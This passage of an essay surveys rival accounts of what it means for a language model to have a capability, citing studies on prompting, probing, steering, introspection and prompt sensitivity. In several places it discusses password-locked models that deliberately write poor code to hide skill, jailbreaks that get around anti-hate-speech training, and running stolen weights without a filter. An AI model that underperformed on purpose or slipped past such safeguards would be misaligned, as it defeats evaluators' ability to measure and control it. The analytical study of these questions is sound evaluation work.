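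Training can also change how often a model tries. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions to reward the first model. Models trained this way produce hate speech much less often. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this training removes the ability to produce it, because the training changes the model little compared with the original training, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Light retraining also reverses the effect, and some prompts get around it. They conclude that the model has become much less likely to try, but would still succeed if it did.

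Jailbreak researchers already rely on some notion of trying. Harding and Sharadin quote one group that counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, even if, for example, its bomb-making instructions were wrong. The group did not define an attempt and relied on human judgement to recognise one. Harding and Sharadin's test could make such judgements more consistent and perhaps automate them.

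Their condition also limits what a tester may do to get a model to succeed. A model that repeats answers the tester put in the prompt would meet the orthodox analysis, but their condition excludes those outputs because the model was copying and not trying to solve the problem. Excluding them makes it fairer to compare two models using the best prompt for each. The condition will be harder to apply when a prompt contains part of the answer or a detailed method.

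### When something prevents a model from using an ability

Commercial models often run behind a content filter, a separate program that blocks certain outputs before users see them. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that, unlike real ones, never makes mistakes and stops a model whenever it is about to write instructions for making a poison. They argue that the model still has the general ability to provide the instructions, even though the model and filter together cannot.

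They compare this to a vase in a thick, well-secured layer of bubble wrap, an example from Mandelkern and colleagues. A person who can break vases still has that general ability, though she can't break this one while it's wrapped. Philosophers say that the wrapping masks the ability, meaning that the ability is present but something in the surroundings prevents it from showing.

The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects that a person is, in an ordinary sense, unable to act if something would stop them and neither its presence nor its effect is up to them, even if they keep the general capacity to act. Clarke's sense of "unable" is the relevant one for a customer who cannot switch off a model's filter. The general capacity matters more to a company deciding how carefully to guard the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter.

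Harding and Sharadin can describe both situations because they also define deployment-specific ability. To measure it, a tester makes three changes to the procedure. First, she chooses test items like those the model will be given in use, such as many reviews of romantic comedies if it will mostly judge those, and decides how much error its users can tolerate. Second, she holds fixed whatever its users cannot change, so a filter they cannot turn off stays on throughout the test. Third, when she tests whether the model is trying, she makes only changes that could occur in practice. If every customer writes in English, she need not test it in Finnish.

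Because of the last change, a model can have a deployment-specific ability through memory alone. If a model has memorised the answers to 500 sums and will never receive any others, its answer changes as it should when the tester replaces one of the 500 with another. Nothing that could happen in use would distinguish it from a model that adds, so it can do the sums within that deployment, just as Kevin can identify the auctioneer's vases. This holds only while the deployment stays the same. If customers begin to send other sums, the model may fail without any warning in its earlier results.

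### A model that cannot try

Lehrer's objection has a counterpart for models. Harding and Sharadin imagine training against hate speech that works so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt it. They think we would then want to say that the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and if so, their definition wrongly implies that it still has the ability.

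The procedure also has trouble with this case. If none of 100 outputs is an attempt, the conditional score is 0/0, which is undefined. "Whenever it tries, it succeeds" is trivially true of anything that never tries, so on that reading a model that had never attempted to write Finnish poetry would be able to write it. To avoid this, the definition has to be about what would happen if the model did try, but a tester who has never seen an attempt has little evidence about that. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether such a claim is definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying".

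They say they could adopt the amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues if they need it. A model would then be able to do X if there were an available action that, if the model tried it, would typically lead to the model doing X. They suggest that, for a model that produces only text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it, which depends on the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it. If training has reduced the probability of hate speech, and of anything that would lead to it, to zero under every prompt, the model cannot produce hate speech.

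This gives the right answer when training is perfect, but real training never is. Suppose the best known jailbreak gives a model a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt. Harding and Sharadin treat availability as a matter of degree and set no threshold, so the amendment does not settle whether this model has the ability. A single user could reasonably say it doesn't, while a company that expected ten million such requests should expect about ten attempts and might well say it does. The amendment also makes a model's ability depend partly on how likely it is to try, which the procedure was meant to set aside.

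Kittle's charge of circularity is weaker against this view of models than against the same view of people. It assumes that trying is just acting, so that nobody can explain being able to try without already knowing what being able to act is. Harding and Sharadin define trying by a pattern in the model's outputs, which a tester can look for before forming any view of what the model can do. They can define availability by probabilities, which the tester can at least estimate.

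### How little "trying" means

Kittle's other objection is that many things have abilities but cannot try. An asteroid, for example, can cause a mass extinction without trying. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that a flower can perhaps try to follow the sun, and that saying a lift can carry three thousand pounds means that it would do so if its operator tried to make it. Kittle answers that there may be nobody who could try to do anything with the asteroid.

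The comparison with the lift suggests another reading, in which the user does the trying and the model is her equipment. Harding and Sharadin don't adopt it because it would turn a claim about the model into a claim about its users, and they want to keep the two separate. Instead, they weaken the meaning of "try" and say it doesn't matter whether a model "really" tries. By their test, a pocket calculator tries to add, which is odd but harmless because a calculator can add.

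In the weaker sense, though, "it would succeed if it tried" gives a user no reason to expect success until she knows how to get the model to try. When a teacher says that a pupil could pass if he tried, she usually means that whether he passes is up to him. But whether a model tries depends mostly on its training and its prompt, which are up to the developer and the user.

A more serious problem is that a test based on outputs cannot distinguish inability from deliberate failure. Without the password, Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models wrote poor code. That code presumably changed when the problem changed and often stayed much the same when the problem was only reworded. If so, it would pass as an attempt. A tester without the password would find many attempts and few successes, and conclude that the models were trying but could not program. Harding and Sharadin's definition still gives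 the right answer, because the password is one of the possible background conditions, but the tester has no way to know that.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that evidence from behaviour will always leave some doubt about which explanation of an output is best. Two explanations may even predict the same outputs under all conditions, and then no behavioural test could show which is right. They expect testers will sometimes have to look inside the model, change how it represents the problem, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

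## The view that the capacity lies inside the model, whatever it shows

On this view, having a capability is a fact about a model's internal structure. The model's behavior is evidence about that structure, but it can be misleading. Suppose two models give the same wrong answers to a set of sums. One contains a working procedure for addition but something stops the result from reaching the output, while the other contains no such procedure. On this view, only the first model can add. The view fits the password-locked models well, since they presumably still contained the skill of programming while they wrote bad code.

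Holders of this view need to explain which internal structures count. Millière and Rathkopf look for a strategy that is general enough to handle new cases. A general procedure for addition would count as competence even if it were nothing like the one children learn at school, but a memorised list of sums would not. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's method just because people do the task differently.

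### How a competent model can fail

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers doubt a model's successes more than its failures out of a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human abilities on thin evidence. But they argue that this uneven doubt is also a bias, and that it doesn't correct the tendency to credit machines too readily. They describe three kinds of what they call "auxiliary factors", which are influences on a model's performance that are not part of the competence being tested.

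On this view, an extra demand in the task can hide a capacity the model has. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

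It can be hard to tell whether a test demands something beyond the capacity it is meant to measure. Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", and the models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

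Millière and Rathkopf would settle such disputes by asking where the failure comes from. They count a demand as auxiliary if the failure arises in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. The rule is sensible, but no one can apply it from scores alone. A critic could also say that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle, and answering that objection would require finding out how the model solves the ordinary version.

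The second kind of factor is a limit on computation, which step-by-step prompts relieve by letting the model write out its working. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can instead repeat part of its internal calculation before it produces a word. In one test item, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars has to buy larger jars, and the model must fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after only a few repetitions, but "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Its parameters and the question stayed the same, and it wrote out no working.

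The third is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned addition on a cycle, like adding hours on a clock. A network could form a general procedure while it still held answers memorised earlier in training, and those answers made it do worse on new sums until further training removed them. This is probably the best of these examples for the view that the capacity lies inside the model, because the researchers could identify the procedure in the network while its scores were still poor.

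### A skill that appeared before the plain prompt worked

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for a similar gap in a small image-generating model. They trained it on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each kind, but left out small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, the model would have to combine a colour and a size that had not appeared together in training. The prompts were short lists of numbers specifying colour and size, and a separate program judged whether each picture was right.

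The researchers saved copies of the model during training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a small blue circle. The plain prompt gave the colour and size in the usual form. The exaggerated prompt specified a stronger blue than usual, for example (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for the amounts of red, green and blue. The internal intervention changed the numbers inside the network as it ran, by adding or subtracting components that represented a concept such as blue.

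The researchers trained the model five times from different starting points. With the plain prompt, some runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. The exaggerated prompt and the internal intervention worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Before that point, none of the methods worked. This suggests that the two special methods did not supply the skill, because if they had, they should have worked on earlier copies of the model too.

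In another test, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into copies saved earlier in training. In cases where the finished model responded to plain prompts, these copies did too, starting from about the point in training when the special methods had begun to work. The researchers infer that later training mostly taught the model to connect its prompts to a skill it already had.

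That connection may never form. Park and colleagues trained another model on photographs of faces that included no women wearing hats. After two million training steps, the model still did not produce a woman in a hat when they asked for one plainly. Yet from about 500,000 steps onward, they could get such pictures by changing the model's internal activity.

An exaggerated prompt is still a prompt, so the orthodox view also implies that the first model could draw small blue circles by 6,000 steps. The hats are a harder case because, if only an internal change produces them, someone who counts only what prompts can bring out has no success to cite, while someone who looks inside the model may say that it had the capability for most of training.

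Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities in this way. But their evidence is mostly about coloured shapes, and they acknowledge that real concepts are often more complicated and that the idea needs more testing on real data. Most things people ask of a language model don't separate into parts as neatly as colour and size do.

### Starting the working from inside a language model

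He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, examined whether they could make a finished language model reason step by step without asking it to.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a list of "features", most of which are zero at any moment. They gave each model 1,000 word problems from the GSM8K training set, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a step-by-step prompt. For each feature k, they compared its average value at the first token of the answer:

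Δₖ = average of k with the step-by-step prompt − average of k with the direct prompt

They took the features with the largest differences in either direction, turned each one up separately, and kept those that helped. They then tried the chosen features on new problems, turning them up only for the first token of the answer and changing nothing else. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

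| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with feature turned up | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

A brief change that is the same for every problem can't contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the arithmetic must have come from the models. The experiment shows that a step-by-step prompt is one of the ways to start a process the models can already carry out. It doesn't show that they could have solved the problems without that process, because they still wrote out some working.

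He and colleagues also checked whether the feature was only tracking the look of a worked answer. They told a model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Next" but not to calculate anything. The feature was less active than with the direct prompt, which suggests it tracks reasoning more than layout.

Scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, did not consistently improve. Step-by-step prompts lowered every model's score there. He and colleagues suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning. But several models' step-by-step answers averaged about 500 tokens with little variation, so a length limit may also have cut many of them off.

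### Probabilities and answers

There is a simpler way to look past what a model says, which is to read its probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned that the verb should be plural can compare two numbers directly:

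P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") and P("is" | "The keys to the cabinet")

Or she can quote the words to the model and ask what comes next. The two methods would agree if the model could report its own predictions perfectly.

Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that six models, including text-davinci-002, assigned to words and sentences with the answers the models gave when asked. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (for example, that an archer released an arrow rather than an interview), and judge whether sentences were grammatical. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers followed the probabilities less closely as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

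Hu and Levy proposed that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, these probabilities are a natural place to look for it. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to language models. People can correct a grammatical slip when they have more time, but he thought more time wouldn't help a model, so its mistakes show a lack of competence. Hu and Levy replied that models do correct some errors when they receive examples or can write out their reasoning.

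These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and Hu and Levy did not put examples in their prompts, though they say doing so might have narrowed the gap. It is also debatable whether the probabilities are "inside" a model. Harding and Sharadin treat a model as a function that turns a list of tokens into scores, and on that definition the probabilities are very close to its output. They are hidden only from someone who sees just the finished text.

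In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, could tell that someone had tampered with its activations. They use "introspection" to mean only an accurate report of an internal state that is caused by that state and that an outsider could not give without special access.

The researchers first found a pattern of activations associated with a concept such as cats, by comparing prompts that asked the model to talk about cats with prompts that asked it to talk about anything. They added this pattern to the model's middle layers while it processed the opening of a prewritten conversation. Then they removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model could not work out the answer from the text, because the text was the same with or without the injection.

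The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. That is a difference of about one "yes" in 1,000 sampled answers, so an ordinary test would have found nothing. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations to word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, approached 100% near layer 60, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

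A different prompt made the signal much more visible in the model's answers. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. But the same document cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. When they asked the Qwen model more vaguely whether any concept seemed particularly salient, it did best after a passage of meaningless filler. This pattern would have been hard to predict, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they do not fully understand it.

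It is uncertain how much of this is introspection. The injections hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The researchers also did much better than chance at recovering which of nine concepts they had injected, although they never recovered cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald, who have done similar work, argue that such readings show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

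Even if the signal is real, it is unclear whether the model as a whole has the ability. In the usual examples of a masked ability, the obstacle is outside the thing that has it, like bubble wrap that keeps a fragile vase from breaking. Here the obstacle is in the model's own last layers. One could say that the model can detect injections but its last layers suppress the report, or that part of the model registers the injection but the model as a whole can't report it. The second description seems at least as good for anyone who cares about what the model does.

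### Whether the network uses what it contains

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to how the network functions. Researchers often decode features by training a probe, a small separate program that tries to predict some fact from the network's activations. A probe's success shows that the information is recoverable, but the network may not use it, just as a historian can date a letter from its paper even if the recipient never noticed the paper. A powerful enough probe may also compute the fact from cruder information in the activations.

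Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal findings can't be interpreted properly without observing what a system does in many different settings. Their subject is whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but much of the argument applies to capabilities too. They describe a probe that seemed to find how a model represents truth but failed when other researchers tried it on sentences containing "not". Even a probe that worked on every sentence might be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what is true. Researchers have to vary the circumstances and see what changes to tell such explanations apart.

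They draw a parallel with an argument in neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers studying electric fish had the same kind of problem. They applied signals across the fish's whole body until they watched fish hunt and learned that prey produce narrower signals. When they switched to narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

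The best reply is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a small model that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It was given only lists of moves, never a board, but probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one, which shows that it was using the information.

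He and colleagues also ran the reverse test, suppressing 25 of the features they had linked to reasoning in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles. The model still wrote long answers. Its GSM8K answers became longer on average, so some of the fall there could be due to answers being cut off. That would not explain the fall on the logic puzzles, where the answers became shorter.

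These experiments rebut the objection that the information may be idle, but they partly support Friedman and Duede's point, because the evidence in each case is a change in what the model does. It is hard to see what would justify calling a structure "the capacity to add" if no change to the prompt or the network ever led to correct sums. "Whatever it shows" is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that a model has a capacity if it contains a structure that produces the right behaviour when nothing interferes. This is close to the orthodox view, except that it also allows evidence from changes inside the network.

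The difference still matters when a model succeeds. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map implied by its predictions contained many impossible streets. Other researchers have found that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each covering a narrow pattern of numbers. If competence requires a general procedure, such a model might get most sums right and still only partly have the capacity to add.

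### What an inner capacity is worth to a user

The shopkeeper who needs a correct total can't amplify a feature inside the model. The method of He and colleagues requires access to the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained on them, and people who use a model through a company's website have neither. Companies can also withdraw access to a model's probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. If the shopkeeper's prompt doesn't bring out a capacity she needs today, the model is no more useful to her for that task than one that lacks it.

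This view is more useful to developers. If Park and colleagues' finding holds for larger models, some failures call for training the model to connect ordinary requests to a skill it already has, which may be much cheaper than teaching the skill. The view also matters to safety testers, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that studying behaviour alone may not be enough to rule out a capability, though they do not claim that hidden capabilities are common.

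A user can sometimes benefit from such a capacity indirectly. Someone who wants grammatical English may do better to have a model write the sentence than to ask it which of two sentences is correct, because writing is closer to the prediction it was trained to do. A model's reports about itself may also be unreliable. The Qwen model nearly always answered that it had detected nothing, even when its middle layers carried a strong signal that something had been injected.

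Knowing what is inside the model could also give her a better reason to trust a success. If researchers had shown that it adds by a general procedure, she could expect it to handle sums that nobody had tested. She would still need to know that her way of asking triggers that procedure and that nothing else in the model interferes with it.

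## The view that success must hold across ordinary ways of asking

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" correctly but fails when asked to add 34 to 23. On the fourth view, the model cannot yet add, because a capability is a pattern of success that persists when a user rewords the request.

People often judge one another this way. A teacher whose pupil knows 7 × 8 but not 8 × 7 will suspect that the pupil has memorized one line of the table. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a paper on how language models compare things, describes an ideal in which a model with a perfect picture of the world would behave identically on logically equivalent requests. Real models fall short of that, so anyone who holds this view has to decide how much inconsistency to accept.

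### Two definitions

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition in their work on the "Master Key Hypothesis", the idea that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations and that researchers can carry it over to another model. Let m(q, p) be the model's score on question q with prompt p. The model has the capability if

average of m(q, p) over questions q and prompts p ≥ τ

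and if the average stays well above the baseline τ when someone slightly rewords the questions or prompts. The definition leaves τ open, though the score from guessing would be a natural choice. Unlike the orthodox analysis, this definition requires success on average, so one brilliant prompt among a thousand mediocre ones makes almost no difference.

The same researchers still call a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (changing the activations as the model runs) can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it. In one experiment, they took a pattern of activations linked to step-by-step reasoning from a model with 14 billion parameters and added it to a related model half the size. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, without it being asked to reason in steps.

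Someone who holds the orthodox view could reply that a "latent" capability is just one that a plain prompt doesn't bring out. The two sides would then agree on the facts but disagree about which of them to call a "capability".

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, define a capability as a consistent pattern over one or more "capability slices", or groups of test items. Items in a slice share the information the model must use, the kind of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form of the answer. For example, arithmetic on figures from a table, with a bare number as the answer, could be one slice. A single failed item isn't enough for a diagnosis, since the model may have made a one-off mistake or the question may have been ambiguous.

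Even a model that fails consistently may still have the ability being tested. Li and colleagues gave a model further training, and its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by nearly half. The model often wrote the correct answer and then kept writing, because the training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When they restored the signal, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further training. The faulty model could still do the reasoning, but it would have been of little use to software that had to read its answers automatically.

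### Maximum, average and minimum

Suppose a developer tests a model with three prompts. An expert's prompt succeeds 95% of the time, a careful user's 60% and a plain one 30%. Of the model's users, 2% write the expert prompt, 38% the careful one and 60% the plain one. Let s(p) be the success rate with prompt p, and w(p) the share of users who write it.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
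|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest s(p) | 95% | What someone can get with the best prompt found |
| Average over users | Σ w(p) s(p) = 0.02 × 95 + 0.38 × 60 + 0.60 × 30 | About 43% | How often present users succeed |
| Minimum | smallest s(p) | 30% | What users get with the worst of the three prompts |

On the orthodox analysis, the model can do the task because it reliably succeeds with the expert prompt. It probably can't if success must be stable, because its success rate falls by half between the careful prompt and the plain one, even though its average would be well above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scored 43% with every prompt would have the same average but be much more stable, so the definition needs its second condition.

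For a harmful task, the highest success rate across prompts matters more, because if a million people used this model, 20,000 of them would have a prompt that works 95% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that different uses call for different summaries. A company that builds a product around one fixed prompt can choose the best one, so the maximum is useful to it. A model's developer may care more about how well performance holds up across wordings. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, combines the two concerns by multiplying the maximum by a "saturation" score:

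saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

This average gives every prompt equal weight. In the example, it would be 62% instead of 43%, and saturation would be 0.67 instead of 0.48. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows how people ask, but here they overstate the model's performance because few people write the expert prompt.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring how well a model does with the worst wording of a request. They think it unrealistic to expect users to master prompt writing, and want a lower bound on what a user will get. They used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each request in a test set, then corrected them by hand. They scored each model by the estimated chance that a judge would prefer its answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across the original requests and their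 paraphrases, but scored 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best.

Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request, which is a harsher test than using the single worst prompt for all of them. In the example above, a minimum taken question by question could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, because the careful prompt might fail on exactly the questions the plain one gets right. Chance also lowers this minimum, so a low score isn't enough to show that wording matters. A model that got every question right half the time, whatever the wording, would get all eleven versions right on only about one question in 2,000.

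### How much of the sensitivity is real

Early measurements found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that in 2023 Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. Mizrahi and colleagues found that changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one small model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%.

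Some of this variation came from the marking method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2, a small Google model, science questions in twelve prompt templates. Its score ranged from 25% to 90% when they marked it by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When a second model read the replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation of the scores across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

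A bad marking rule can make scores collapse. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice questions, but their scoring program read only the first character of each reply. It therefore marked a reply that began "Let's" as wrong, and scores fell by 72 to 88%. Looking for the final answer in the same replies recovered nearly all of the loss. A similar problem probably explains another of their results, in which one model's scores for classifying film reviews as positive or negative differed by 92 points between the best and worst wordings. The model must have scored below 9% with the worst wording, when guessing would have given about 50%.

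But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of replies, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates. On GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. Wordings that help with one question hurt with another, and these effects cancel out in the average but not for a person who asks one question once. Sadrieh likewise found that a single template was rarely best or worst for every question.

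Repeating a prompt word for word may not reveal that a model's answer depends on the wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick twenty genes from experimental data. Some gave very similar lists each time they received the same prompt, but a quite different list when the researchers changed the wording slightly.

### Measurements on newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the tests.

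| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models remain sensitive to the form of a prompt, and that seems right for typos. But paraphrasing, which is closest to what most people mean by asking in a different way, barely reduced Opus 4.5's performance. It reduced GPT-5's performance more, but the researchers had set that model's reasoning to the minimum.

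They also separated variation between questions from variation between wordings of the same question. If a model answers a question correctly under a share c of the wordings, wording contributes c(1 − c) to the variance for that question. This is zero when the model is right under every wording or none, and greatest when it is right under half of them. Wording accounted for about half of the total variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares don't show how often a user will get a wrong answer, because wording can account for a large share of the variance even in a model that rarely fails and so has little variance in total.

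Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt hardly affected the scores of models that reason before answering. He tested them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with a bare request, a detailed expert prompt and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores so close to 100% leave little room for a better prompt to help, though a worse one could still have hurt. Ku changed only the instructions around each question, whereas Romanou and colleagues changed the question itself. That difference, along with the reasoning setting, may explain why GPT-5's scores varied so much less in his results than in theirs.

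Other evidence suggests that sensitivity to rewording is shrinking. *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, counts a model as consistent only if it solves both of two equivalent versions of a problem. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on this measure than on single versions, while the scores of the latest and strongest models fell less. But Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation between size and the effect of wording among ten small models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters.

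Typos still lower models' scores, even with reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in one word out of ten. GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. The sample was only 100 questions from each of four tests, so the difference between the two modes could be partly chance. Romanou and colleagues found that word-level changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also found that adding "um" or "you know" did little harm in the open models they studied. Filler words only add familiar tokens, whereas a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual ones.

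Developers have released newer models since these tests. On the evidence so far, users of strong reasoning models have less reason to worry about wording than users did in 2023, but they should still check the spelling in important questions.

### Objections and replies

People also fail when someone puts a question badly, and we wouldn't say that a doctor can't diagnose appendicitis just because she missed it in a patient who described his pain confusingly. A sensible version of the view would therefore count only requests that a competent reader could understand. A defender can reply that most of the prompts in these studies meet that standard, including the juggler problem of 2022 and a question in which "explains" has become "expkains". The standard would exclude some of the failures caused by typos. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, and if a typo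 changes a number, a human reader may not be able to recover it either.

A reworded request may also set a different task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews evidence that a prompt both states a task and influences which task the model infers. Romanou and colleagues treat a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. By that rule, "reply with only the number" is a harmless addition to a word problem, yet it kept text-davinci-002 from writing out the working it needed. Requests with the same correct answer can differ in difficulty, for a person as well as a model. This is a good reason not to treat every drop in score as a sign that the model lacks the skill, but it doesn't help the user, who may not know that her wording has made the task harder.

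The average also depends on the mix of prompts, which someone has to choose. In the example, if a third of the plain users became careful ones, the average would rise from 43% to about 49%. Researchers seldom know the real mix and often have a model generate one. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), for instance, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each instruction in five styles to imitate the variety of users. Romanou and colleagues warn that such paraphrases may be easier than what people write, because a model tends to standardise the language, so their low figures for paraphrase may be too optimistic.

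This is more a practical difficulty than a flaw in the idea. A company that runs a model could estimate the mix from the requests it receives, if it had permission to use them. Even when the mix is unknown, the average must lie between the lowest and highest success rates. The mix hardly matters if all the ordinary prompts score between 96% and 98%, but if they score between 30% and 95%, the developer should report the whole range.

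The harder objection is that users learn better ways of asking. Suppose a newspaper prints the expert prompt and half of all users adopt it, while the rest phrase their requests in the same proportions as before. The average rises to about 69%, although nobody has changed the model. If the average defines the capability, a newspaper article may have given the model a new ability, an odd result that the orthodox analysis avoids.

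One reply is that users won't learn enough about wording for this to matter much. Cao and colleagues found almost no overlap between the wordings that different models handled worst, and they could not reliably predict the worst wordings from a model's internal states. So a user has no simple rule for avoiding them, and what she learns about one model may not help with the next. But the 2022 sentence "Let's think step by step" was easy to learn and worked on many tasks, so the reply can't be right in general. Finding out how much users learn would require trials with people.

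Developers can also make models less sensitive to wording, so that users have less to learn. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction and adjusted how the training combined them, because different phrasings often pulled the same parameter in opposite directions. When training could change every parameter, this nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

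A defender could also accept the odd result and use the mix of prompts from a particular date. The claim would then be "this model succeeds 43% of the time for the people who use it now". That helps a shopkeeper who writes prompts much as those people do. It is less convincing as an account of what "can" means, because it makes a model's abilities depend partly on its users' skill.

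## The view that a capability claim is incomplete until its conditions are named

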